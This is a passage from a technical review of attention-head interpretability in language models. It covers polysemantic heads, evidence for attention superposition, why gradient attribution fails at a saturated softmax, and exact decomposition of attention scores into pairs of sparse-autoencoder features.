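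One of these was an early-layer head known for helping to compute the width of a line of text by attending from a newline to the previous newline. On ordinary text, it also did two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" back to "1". It also attended from the later parts of long words to the earlier parts, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined and formed separate clusters in PCA plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs.

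This head is among the clearest cases the researchers found, but the description of it was still incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed that cutoff.

Researchers usually attribute polysemantic neurons in MLP layers to superposition, but a polysemantic attention head doesn't have to involve superposition. Suppose a head writes a·u₁ + b·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, a carries information about years, and b about newlines. A later layer can recover a by reading along u₁ and b by reading along u₂, without using any other head. A neuron writes a single number along a single direction, so if it is active for both years and newlines, a later layer needs other neurons to tell which of them occurred. Luger and colleagues regard that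 as superposition by definition.

When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the model needs information from outside the neuron to tell them apart, but not necessarily from other neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chen and Olah describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to three unrelated word patterns. No other neuron distinguished the patterns, but the model could still tell them apart by combining the neuron with the rest of the residual stream. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their line-width head is in superposition with other heads or merely polysemantic.

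The answer-selection head led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier work had found that it chose answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud in the PCA plots. Feature pairs suggested a common template in which key-side features mark content as relevant, query-side features mark that the model is about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. The template fitted a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, although different features were active in each.

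Luger and colleagues then projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found other kinds of "relevant content" features, which were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream but which the head mapped to similar keys. By contrast, when they ran the same analysis on the line-width head's behaviour on years, they found only features about years.

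The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head does one general job, which may need many dimensions to describe, but they say they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to predict what the head will do on new text. Without such a description, it is hard to tell a single flexible behaviour from a collection of similar ones.

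A third head, in the middle layers, shows that a partial explanation can be correct but far from complete. It attended mostly between places, people and teams, but from "Madrid" it attended to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who had played for Real Madrid. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one of the five cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, compared with 20% expected by chance.

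Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression, and they also found it in the head's weights. They measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. After they subtracted averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

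The rule explained the constructed sentences much better than ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The cause was a Zambia feature at the "a", which an earlier head had written there after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With each of 51 other African countries in its place, the median attention was 0.27. This fits the suppression rule, but many other examples involved no places, or only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

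The number of polysemantic heads depends on what counts as one job. Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Excluding sinks, the median head put just 23% of its attention into its most common operation. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse and only one as nearly pure. When Oskin merged the operations into four broad families, 191 heads came out as nearly purely local. Most of the twelve operations are defined by distance or position rather than meaning, so the answer-selection head would probably look diffuse on this test, since relevant content can be anywhere.

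### One job can involve several heads

If several heads share one behaviour, studying each head separately may be misleading. Researchers call this sharing "attention superposition", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads they use. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when one looks at several heads together. Both senses require more than several heads taking part in a behaviour.

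An early example shows why claims of attention head superposition need care. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a small model on rules such as "after 0 and then 1, predict 4" and "after 0 and then 2, predict 5". One head cannot follow both rules by attending to the 0, since it would copy the same thing from it each time. The researchers described the model's solution as attention head superposition. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (Conerly, Jermyn and Olah, 2023) explains that two heads are enough for a large number of such rules. One head attends to the current token and predicts as though a 0 had occurred. The other attends to the 0 if there is one and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. Because this is an ordinary conditional rule divided between two heads, the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the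 right description. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* adds that, in general, a researcher who sees superposition might simply not understand the algorithm.

A later toy model shows more convincingly that superposition is possible. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers generated five artificial attentional features and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. The learned weights arranged the five features in a regular geometric pattern, much like those that ordinary features form in superposition. This tended to happen only when each feature's OV circuit was sparse. The researchers supplied the attention patterns as random inputs, so the model never had to compute them from queries and keys.

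*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports preliminary signs of this difficulty in a small transformer that learned its own attention patterns. A layer of eight small heads had to handle 12,800 classes. The heads' average attention to the correct token levelled off at about 0.8 instead of approaching 1, and heads with the same average patterns often behaved differently on individual sequences. The task was synthetic, so the result does not show that language models behave the same way.

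The main quantitative evidence for attention superposition in a language model comes from Jermyn and colleagues, who trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer transformer. These transcoders move features between positions using learned mixtures of a layer's own attention patterns. The researchers also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers said these results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

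This comparison measures how compactly a layer can be described, averaged over a lot of text. It is good evidence that single heads are poor units for describing an attention layer, but superposition is not the only possible reason. Several heads might do similar work that is readable in each of them, and a feature that draws on all of them would still shorten the description. The restricted version also could not subtract one head's pattern from another's, which many of the unrestricted features did.

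In a second experiment, Jermyn and colleagues looked for representations shared between layers. They trained SAEs on the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs at the same error. Two layers with exactly the same features would give a saving of half, so the result suggests that these layers share a great deal of content. But value vectors contain what a head could copy and don't show where it attends. Both layers read the same residual stream, so they could hold the same information and use it for different purposes.

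He et al. traced their small learned heads back to the original heads and found that about 25% of them were spread across more than one. One learned head, which performed induction for the word "you", drew almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Both were already recognisable as induction heads, so the behaviour was shared between them but not hidden.

Bushnaq and colleagues have causal evidence that several attention heads depend on a common component, from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-1 pieces that can extend over several heads. Removing one query piece in layer 1 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. They also found weak signs that different heads use this piece to fetch different information. But one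 of the heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so anyone looking at that head alone could have found the behaviour.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments, wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of attention superposition, though they still suspect it exists. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a measurement averaged over a whole layer can suggest that something is common without identifying a single case. The lack of a confirmed case is also not strong evidence against attention superposition, because researchers using HeadVis mostly inspect heads one at a time and would miss a behaviour that no single head shows. To make a convincing case, researchers would need to identify a specific behaviour and a small group of heads that produce it together, then show that the behaviour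 can't be read from any of those heads alone.

How widely a model spreads its attention across heads also seems to depend on training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. On average, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads to account for 90% of a connection in the attribution graph. In one example, a connection ran through more than forty heads in the ordinary model and five in the sparse one. Those forty heads may all do much the same thing, so this isn't evidence of superposition. But each head has its own scores and softmax, so breaking down one head's scores would explain only a fraction of that connection.

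## Why gradients through the softmax can miss what matters

Attribution with frozen attention patterns gives no credit to a feature that acts only by raising an attention score. Letting the pattern vary and differentiating through the softmax credits the feature for the attention it attracts. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a feature that determines where a head attends can be a very large change.

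### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Swapping in a node's value from a contrasting prompt, as in the "teacher" and "teachers" example, is called activation patching, and it measures the node's effect directly. If m is the output measure, a the node's activation on the original (clean) prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting one, the effect is

effect = m(clean run with a replaced by a′) − m(clean run)

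Each node needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching avoids the reruns by assuming that m is linear in a:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient comes from the clean run, so two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every node at once.

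Marks and colleagues applied this to SAE features in Pythia-70M, including features of each layer's attention output. The estimates were mostly accurate compared with exact patching, but they were too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The researchers therefore scored the nodes in their circuits with integrated gradients, which replaced the single gradient with an average over ten points on the straight line from a′ to a. This takes more compute, and the extra compute grows with the number of points and the depth of the model.

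Features of an attention output come after the softmax, so they describe what the layer produced. In the circuit for continuing a number sequence, for example, some features in layer 3's attention output perform induction on one particular number, and others advance many different numbers to the next. How a head found the earlier number is hard to infer from the edges leading to those features. Backpropagation doesn't hold the attention pattern constant, so each edge combines what the source contributed by being copied with what it contributed by changing the pattern. The edge formula also takes gradients only at the clean activations, without the averaging that Marks and colleagues used for nodes.

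### A saturated softmax

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, with scores of 12 and 2, and one feature supplies 10 of the 12 points. The first weight is A = 0.99995, and its slope with respect to its own score is

A(1 − A) ≈ 0.000045

The gradient therefore predicts that removing the feature will lower the weight by 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. In fact both scores become 2 and the weight falls to 0.5. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

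The gradient most underestimates the features that most strongly determine where the head attends. Each additional point of lead over the other position divides the slope by about 2.7, while the true effect of removing the whole lead stays close to a half.

The gradient can also miss large effects when the attention weight is near zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001 to reach 0.5, the score must rise by almost 7 points, but the gradient predicts that this would increase the weight by only 0.007.

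Integrated gradients does much better, because some of its points fall where the curve is steep. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues used, the estimated fall in the first example is 0.62, which is about a quarter too high but large enough for the feature to be noticed. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the version that researchers use to trace edges between whole heads and MLP layers, in which the path runs between the input embeddings of the two prompts. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the gradients, to avoid flat regions. Extra points did not always help, since its scores got worse with more than five steps.

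### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues proposed a more direct repair. When a query or key changes, their method AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

estimate = Σ_k (A′(q, k) − A(q, k)) · ∂m/∂A(q, k)

When the query changes, the method computes A′ from the contrasting prompt's query and the clean prompt's keys. When a key changes, it recomputes the attention weights of every later position that can attend to that key and adds up the effects. In the example, the method gives the correct fall of 0.5.

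Recomputing the softmax was mainly meant to reduce false negatives. Researchers usually check the top-ranked nodes by exact patching, which exposes any that the gradient overrated, but they don't check the nodes it ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues compared true and estimated ranks in Pythia-12B on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, with Beijing and China as the contrast. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and many of these caused large changes in attention weights, as expected from saturation. They found that recomputing the softmax had "a major impact on reducing the false negative rate". The ranks come from a single pair of prompts, although the fix also did well in tests on models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

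Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The full AtP\* method also addresses cases where a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. That part requires an additional backward pass for every layer, and Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving it out when studying attention nodes over many prompts.

This fix is limited for feature circuits because it applies to whole query and key vectors, immediately before the softmax. When an SAE feature several layers earlier affects an attention score, the estimate of its effect still depends on the gradient through the saturated softmax. Kramár and colleagues suggested applying their method to SAE features but did not test it.

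### When changing one score has no effect

Even exact patching can miss an important score if another position holds the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the first two positions hold the same information. If one of their scores drops, the head attends to the other position and copies the same information, so the output changes only if both scores drop.

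The gradient for a score s_j has the same blind spot. Writing g_k for ∂m/∂A_k,

∂m/∂s_j = A_j Σ_k A_k (g_j − g_k)

If all the positions that receive attention are equally useful, every difference g_j − g_k with nonzero weight is zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found cases of it in every input they tested, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input across models and datasets. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose.

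The GIM method flattens the softmax during the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, this raises the third weight from 0.003 to 0.04, so the comparison with the useless third position affects the gradient more. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores at once. It doesn't fix ordinary saturation, since with scores of 12 and 2 it would still predict a fall of less than 0.07.

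GIM also treats normalisation denominators as constants and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. Without the halving, the gradient can overestimate an input's effect, which is the opposite of the error caused by saturation. For example, if an input x = 3 produces a query of 4x and a key of 5x, the score is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting x to zero reduces it to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the change in x gives 360 instead of 180, because it counts the contribution of x once through the query and again through the key.

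On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on one of the two measures, against 1.56 for the better version of integrated gradients, and the two methods were about equal on the other. These results aren't strong evidence for the softmax change in particular. Edin and colleagues removed each part of GIM in turn on a related task, ranking the words of a prompt by importance, and the softmax change usually mattered least. For Gemma 2 (2B) on yes/no questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without constant denominators, and to 0.09 without the halving.

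### Passing relevance back through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces plain gradients with rules for passing the model's output score back one layer at a time. The rules divide each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit whose share is 4, they receive 3 and 1. Attention needs an additional rule because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

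One version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. The values receive all the credit, and the queries and keys get none. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights. It then passes the weights' half back to the scores,

R(s_i) = s_i (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_j R(A_j))

and divides each score's share equally between the query and the key. Here R stands for the share of credit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this softmax rule by multiplying each score by its ordinary gradient, so the saturation problem returns. Suppose the head with scores of 12 and 2 has a share of 10, all of it from copying the first position. The weights receive 5, but the first score receives only 12 × 5 × 0.000045, or about 0.003.

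*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of AttnLRP. The first is that splitting credit equally between factors gives results that depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them credits of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. The product is the same either way, and setting any one of the numbers to zero removes all 24. In small attention networks without a softmax, AttnLRP's scores for two equivalent orderings had a correlation of only 0.79.

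Their second objection concerns the softmax rule. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, to classify film reviews. They then measured how the output changed when they removed one token at a time. On short reviews, CP-LRP's scores correlated with these changes at 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could do better in earlier ones.

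The self-repair result of Edin et al. may answer this second objection. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one alone changes little, so a method that credits both will agree poorly with the effects of removing single tokens. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of importance. In that test, AttnLRP did slightly better on short reviews and CP-LRP on long ones. Their study was also limited to BERT and toy networks, and they proposed no replacement rule.

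A method that treats attention weights as constants can still predict patching effects well. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does this, and replaces the gradients in attribution patching with LRP coefficients. On sentences in which GPT-2 Large has to pick the right name, the change raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs. On subject-verb agreement, RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, and finding them took no more compute than ordinary attribution patching.

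The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and the comparison did not include queries or keys as separate nodes. RelP may have succeeded partly because little of the effect on such tests passes through attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole hidden state. A feature whose only role is to raise an attention score contributes only to the remaining 10%, and RelP gives it no credit.

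### Second-order and measured corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that fixing one nonlinearity at a time overlooks most of the error. If δ = a′ − a is the change in a node and H the matrix of second derivatives of m, the leading error of attribution patching is

½ δᵀ H δ

This depends on how the whole network after the node responds. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the node, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local fixes such as AtP\* and GIM are incomplete. But the local quantity they describe is the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function, and AtP\*'s softmax step applies only to queries and keys, so the comparison gives little evidence about that step.

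Adding the second-order term costs about three times as much as one backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. A saturated softmax shows why the steps are necessary. With scores of 12 and 2, where the true fall in the first weight is 0.50, the methods' formulas give these estimates:

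| Method | Estimated fall in weight |
|---|---|
| Attention weights held constant | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00045 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.0027 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 0.62 |
| Softmax recomputed | 0.50 |

The second derivative is also tiny where the curve is flat, so a single correction hardly helps.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch some components exactly, measure how far the gradient estimates were off, and use those errors to adjust the remaining estimates, without modelling the cause of the errors. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% for the average effects of attention heads on factual completion in two Qwen models. They warn that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from those components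 is faithful.

Plain attribution patching is now best used as a first filter. On the subject-verb circuits, RelP now does as well as ten-step integrated gradients with less compute, but both remain in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both to score components. AtP\*'s softmax step is still useful alongside the second-order and measured corrections because, for a single changed query or key, it is exact and takes little compute.

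## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Gradients are unreliable at the softmax, but the attention scores that enter it are bilinear, so researchers can split them into parts exactly. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues used this decomposition to add attention to attribution graphs, and called the method QK attribution. Several groups had split scores similarly in 2024, mostly for a few heads in GPT-2 small.

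### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer. The vector at each position is then a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error:

x_q = Σ_i f_i(x_q) v_i + b + ε_q

x_k = Σ_j f_j(x_k) v_j + b + ε_k

Substituting both sums into s(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k and multiplying out gives nine kinds of term, which add up exactly to the score:

| | Key feature j | Key bias | Key error |
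|---|---|---|---|
| **Query feature i** | f_i(x_q) f_j(x_k) v_iᵀ W_QK v_j | f_i(x_q) v_iᵀ W_QK b | f_i(x_q) v_iᵀ W_QK ε_k |
| **Query bias** | f_j(x_k) bᵀ W_QK v_j | bᵀ W_QK b | bᵀ W_QK ε_k |
| **Query error** | f_j(x_k) ε_qᵀ W_QK v_j | ε_qᵀ W_QK b | ε_qᵀ W_QK ε_k |

The pair weight, v_iᵀ W_QK v_j, depends only on the model and the SAE. A feature-feature term is this weight multiplied by the two features' activations, so the term captures matches between the two tokens and is zero unless both features are active.

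A term that combines the query bias with a key feature raises the score of any position with that feature, whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found a clear example in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, where one head attended to square brackets from every kind of token. They traced this mainly to a constant bias in the head acting on bracket features, rather than to any particular query feature.

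The terms in the key-bias column have the same value at every key position, so the softmax cancels them. The error terms are the part of the score that the features don't explain. Some of them are partly interpretable, because they pair a known feature on one side with an error on the other.

Ge and colleagues had written the residual vector x as a different sum. They trained a separate dictionary for each component that writes to the stream, so x is the sum of the features and errors from every earlier layer, plus the token's position embedding. Each term in the attention score then shows which layers wrote its two features. An SAE trained on the stream itself shows only that the features are present, but it leaves one error per position instead of one for every earlier component.

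Splitting the score does not explain why the features were active. Ge and colleagues therefore treat each important feature in a pair as a new target, trace it back with attention held fixed, and split the score of any other head that matters. In their "WebM" example, much of the previous-token head's score on the previous token came from layer-0 attention features that carry information about position.

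### Normalisation, biases and rotary embeddings

Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation step before W_Q and W_K with a linear version specific to the prompt, and apply it to each feature direction before multiplying out the score. The simplest linear version holds the divisor constant, as attribution graphs do. If the step divides the query vector by 2 and the key vector by 4, every pair weight shrinks by a factor of 8.

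This adjustment keeps the sum exact but hides two effects. The query-side divisor is the same for all of a query's scores, so a feature that lengthens the query vector flattens the whole attention pattern, but no term in the list represents this effect. The key-side divisor differs between positions, so the key-bias terms no longer cancel completely.

Some models also add learned bias vectors to their queries and keys. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a technical note, shows how to absorb these into the residual vectors. If the query is W_Q x_q + b_Q, one can find a vector c_q for which W_Q c_q = b_Q, and do the same for the key. The score becomes

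s(q, k) = (x_q + c_q)ᵀ W_QK (x_k + c_k)

In the table of terms, c_q and c_k simply join the bias on their side.

Rotary embeddings rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. Only the difference between the two angles affects the score, so the pair weight becomes a function of distance:

w_ij(q, k) = v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(k−q) W_K v_j

Here R_(k−q) is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Suppose two features produce query and key vectors that point the same way in a plane that rotates by 0.1 radians per token. If the pair adds 2 to the attention score at distance zero, it adds 2 × cos(1) = 1.08 when the tokens are ten apart. At sixteen tokens apart, its contribution is slightly negative, even though both features are as active as before.

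The same note keeps W_QK fixed by moving the rotations into the residual vectors. A researcher can then analyse one matrix per head instead of one per distance, but the feature directions change with position. The construction requires W_Q and W_K to be numerically safe to invert, and the note reports that they are in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 (2B).

### Ranking the terms

Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size and show a description of the feature on each side. Their interface can also sum over one side, which gives a single number per feature. For a query feature, the total over everything on the key side is

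m_i = f_i(x_q) v_iᵀ W_QK x_k

These totals require much less computation than the pairs, because the product of W_QK and x_k can be computed once and reused for every query feature. They also measure a causal effect, since removing feature i from the query vector, with the normalisation held constant, lowers the score by exactly m_i.

However, a feature's total can hide interactions that cancel out. If a query feature adds 3 to the score through one key feature and subtracts 3 through another, its total is zero, and only the list of pairs shows the two effects. The query-side and key-side totals also cover the same interactions, so adding a query feature's total to a key feature's total counts their shared term twice. Removing both query feature i and key feature j lowers the score by the sum of their totals minus the term for the pair.

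### A worked example

Suppose two features are active at the query position, with activations of 2 and 1, and two are active at a key position, with activations of 3 and 1. The pair weight is 0.5 for the first query feature and first key feature, and 0.8 for the second query feature and second key feature. The other two pairs have weights of zero, and there are no biases or errors. The two nonzero pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the attention score is 3.8.

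The first pair supplies 79% of the score, but that alone doesn't show that it is why the head attends there. If the head can also attend to another position with a score of 3.3, the first position receives a weight of only 0.62. To tell whether the first pair explains even that weight, we also need to know which pairs produced the other position's score.

In one case, the rival has the same two key features, with activations of 2.5 and 1:

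| | First position | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pair** | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Second pair** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Score** | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Removing the first query feature lowers both scores to 0.8, so the weight on the first position falls only from 0.62 to 0.50. Now suppose that the first position's terms stay the same, but the rival's 3.3 points come from the query bias and a key feature found nowhere else. Removing the first query feature then leaves 0.8 against 3.3, and the weight on the first position falls to 0.08.

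Splitting the difference between two scores is therefore more informative than splitting one of them, and it is just as exact:

s(q, k) − s(q, r) = x_qᵀ W_QK (x_k − x_r)

This removes everything the two positions share, but the analyst has to choose the rival r. Using the average of all other positions avoids the choice, though in a long prompt hundreds of irrelevant tokens may outweigh the one strong rival in that average.

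### Precedents on a single task

Much of the early work used the task from "Interpretability in the Wild", in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Researchers already knew which heads did this and roughly what information they used, so they could check a decomposition against those findings.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built their dictionaries by hand from three properties of each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and the order of the two. The feature for a name was the average activation over prompts with that name, minus the overall average. When they split attention scores into terms for pairs of these features, many terms were close to zero, and the few large ones were those expected from the known circuit.

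This shows that a short list of pairs can exist, at least for a task with three known properties. Trained SAEs did not always find the features needed for such a list. In the queries of one head that copies the answer, both names mattered about equally, but SAEs trained on the task consistently found features for the correct name and few for the repeated one. The features for the correct name were slightly larger. When Makelov and colleagues artificially shrank them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. An SAE can therefore miss a query feature that matters because another feature is slightly larger.

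Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer. They froze attention patterns when tracing features back, and acknowledged that this left the QK circuits unexplained. But their features showed what information was available to the QK circuits. Earlier work had found that the model used a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. Three features suggested that it was whether the name had come before or after "and".

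They tested this without the SAEs, by replacing the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and extra text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 43% for outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside".

Combining these features with SAEs on the residual stream shows how the signal guides attention. In one path, a layer-8 head copies the "and" features to the last token, where a layer-9 head uses them in its query. Eight pairs of features explain 62% of the variance in the path's attention scores over 100 prompts, and all the terms that contain an error explain about 15%. On the key side, the main features mark a name that follows "and". The pairs lower that name's score if it is the repeated name and raise it if the repeated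 name came before "and", in which case the name after "and" is the correct answer.

Ge and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion by splitting attention scores. The heads that copy the answer attended to a feature for the second of two joined names when the sentence contained "John and Mary", but to a feature for a person likely to be the main topic when it contained "Mary and John". A circuit drawn at the level of heads looks the same for both sentences. They closely examined only one sentence of each kind, and they named dependence on particular inputs as a limitation of the method.

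### Reading pairs from the weights

Because pair weights don't depend on a prompt, it is possible to tabulate them without running the model. The values below come from one head in layer 13 of Gemma 2 (2B), with public SAEs of about 16,000 features per layer and rotary embeddings ignored. They are among the largest for that head:

| | Key: conditional phrases or questions | Key: technical performance terms |
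|---|---|---|
| **Query: conditional phrases or questions** | 0.328 | −0.327 |
| **Query: technical performance terms** | −0.324 | 0.322 |

Each feature raises the attention score when paired with itself and lowers it when paired with the other. The table is almost exactly rank 1, so a single direction accounts for all four entries. If one feature has a coordinate of 0.57 along that direction and the other has −0.57, the products of these coordinates match the entries to within 0.004. The same head has several other groups of four pairs with this structure. A ranked list of pairs can therefore be much longer than it needs to be to describe the head's behaviour.

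Tables like this also show little about ordinary text. Two features with a large pair weight may never occur in the same prompt, and the automatic descriptions of these Gemma features are often poor.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds competition between keys to the weight-based approach. Raw scores cannot show which key would win, so for each query feature it computes the score with every key feature in the dictionary and applies a softmax across them. This gives the share of attention that one feature would give to another, and it identifies query features that concentrate on a few keys and key features that attract many queries. But in a real prompt, the competitors are token positions with many active features each, and most features in the dictionary are absent, so a key feature that gets little attention in this simulation could easily get the most in a given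 sentence.

### Training the pairs to be sparse

In *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) changed the features instead of sorting through the pairs afterwards. They argued that ordinary dictionaries waste capacity on differences between low scores, even though the softmax turns those scores into weights near zero. They trained one sparse network to produce all of a layer's queries and another to produce its keys, mainly by making the resulting attention patterns match the real ones.

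They then computed the weight of every pair for every head and trained a mask to delete as many pairs as possible while preserving the patterns. In layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, each network had 2,400 features, so a layer with 12 heads had about 69 million weights. The mask deleted more than 99.9% of them and left between 25,000 and 51,000. Substituting the reconstructed patterns into the model recovered almost all the performance lost by deleting the patterns, although deleting them did comparatively little damage.

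Some of the surviving pairs were interpretable. One query feature was active on the names of months and attended to numbers that might be the day of the month. Another was active on a large share of tokens and made several heads attend to the start of the text, which suggests that a feature can make a head attend to its default position. Many other features and pairs were hard to interpret. Between 80% and 95% of the features in each network were never active after training.

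This method handles competition between positions better than a list of exact terms does, because the mask can delete a pair that adds the same amount to every position. But the remaining pairs add up to the score of a trained imitation of the head, and the real head may compute its pattern from other features. The method also has to build the full table of pairs before shrinking it, which Wynroe and Sharkey warned could become a bottleneck. They tested only one small model.

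### What the list of terms leaves out

Kamath and colleagues kept the exact sum despite its length, and describe their approach as "somewhat brute force". Researchers still have to read the lists to find inhibition at other positions, although Luger and colleagues sped this up by computing the lists on demand.

Ranking a long list of terms can mislead even when only one position matters. Ten thousand terms averaging 0.0003 points add up to 3 points, as much as the leading pair in the worked example, but none of them would appear near the top. The ranking also depends on the dictionary. If a finer dictionary replaced each feature in the leading pair with three similar ones that are active together, the 3 points could be spread over nine pairs of about 0.33 each. The second pair, with 0.8, would then rank first, although the model had not changed.

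The lists of active features and the SAE errors both tend to grow with depth. The residual-stream SAEs that Ge and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small explained 99% of the variance before the first attention layer, with about 7 features active per token. Before the last attention layer, they explained 86%, with about 121 active. Because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, errors on both sides affect it. For example, penalising total activity is known to make SAE activations too small. If every activation is 10% too small, the feature-feature terms contain 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score, and the error terms contain the other 19%. Ge and colleagues retrained part of each SAE to reduce this shrinkage. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which uses no trained features, also leaves part of each score unexplained.

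Another way to reduce the work is to change the model so that there are far fewer attention scores to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* traces query and key vectors back to graph features separately. In its version of GPT-2 with sparse attention, a graph edge depends on 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions than in the ordinary model, but each remaining score can still have as many feature pairs as before.

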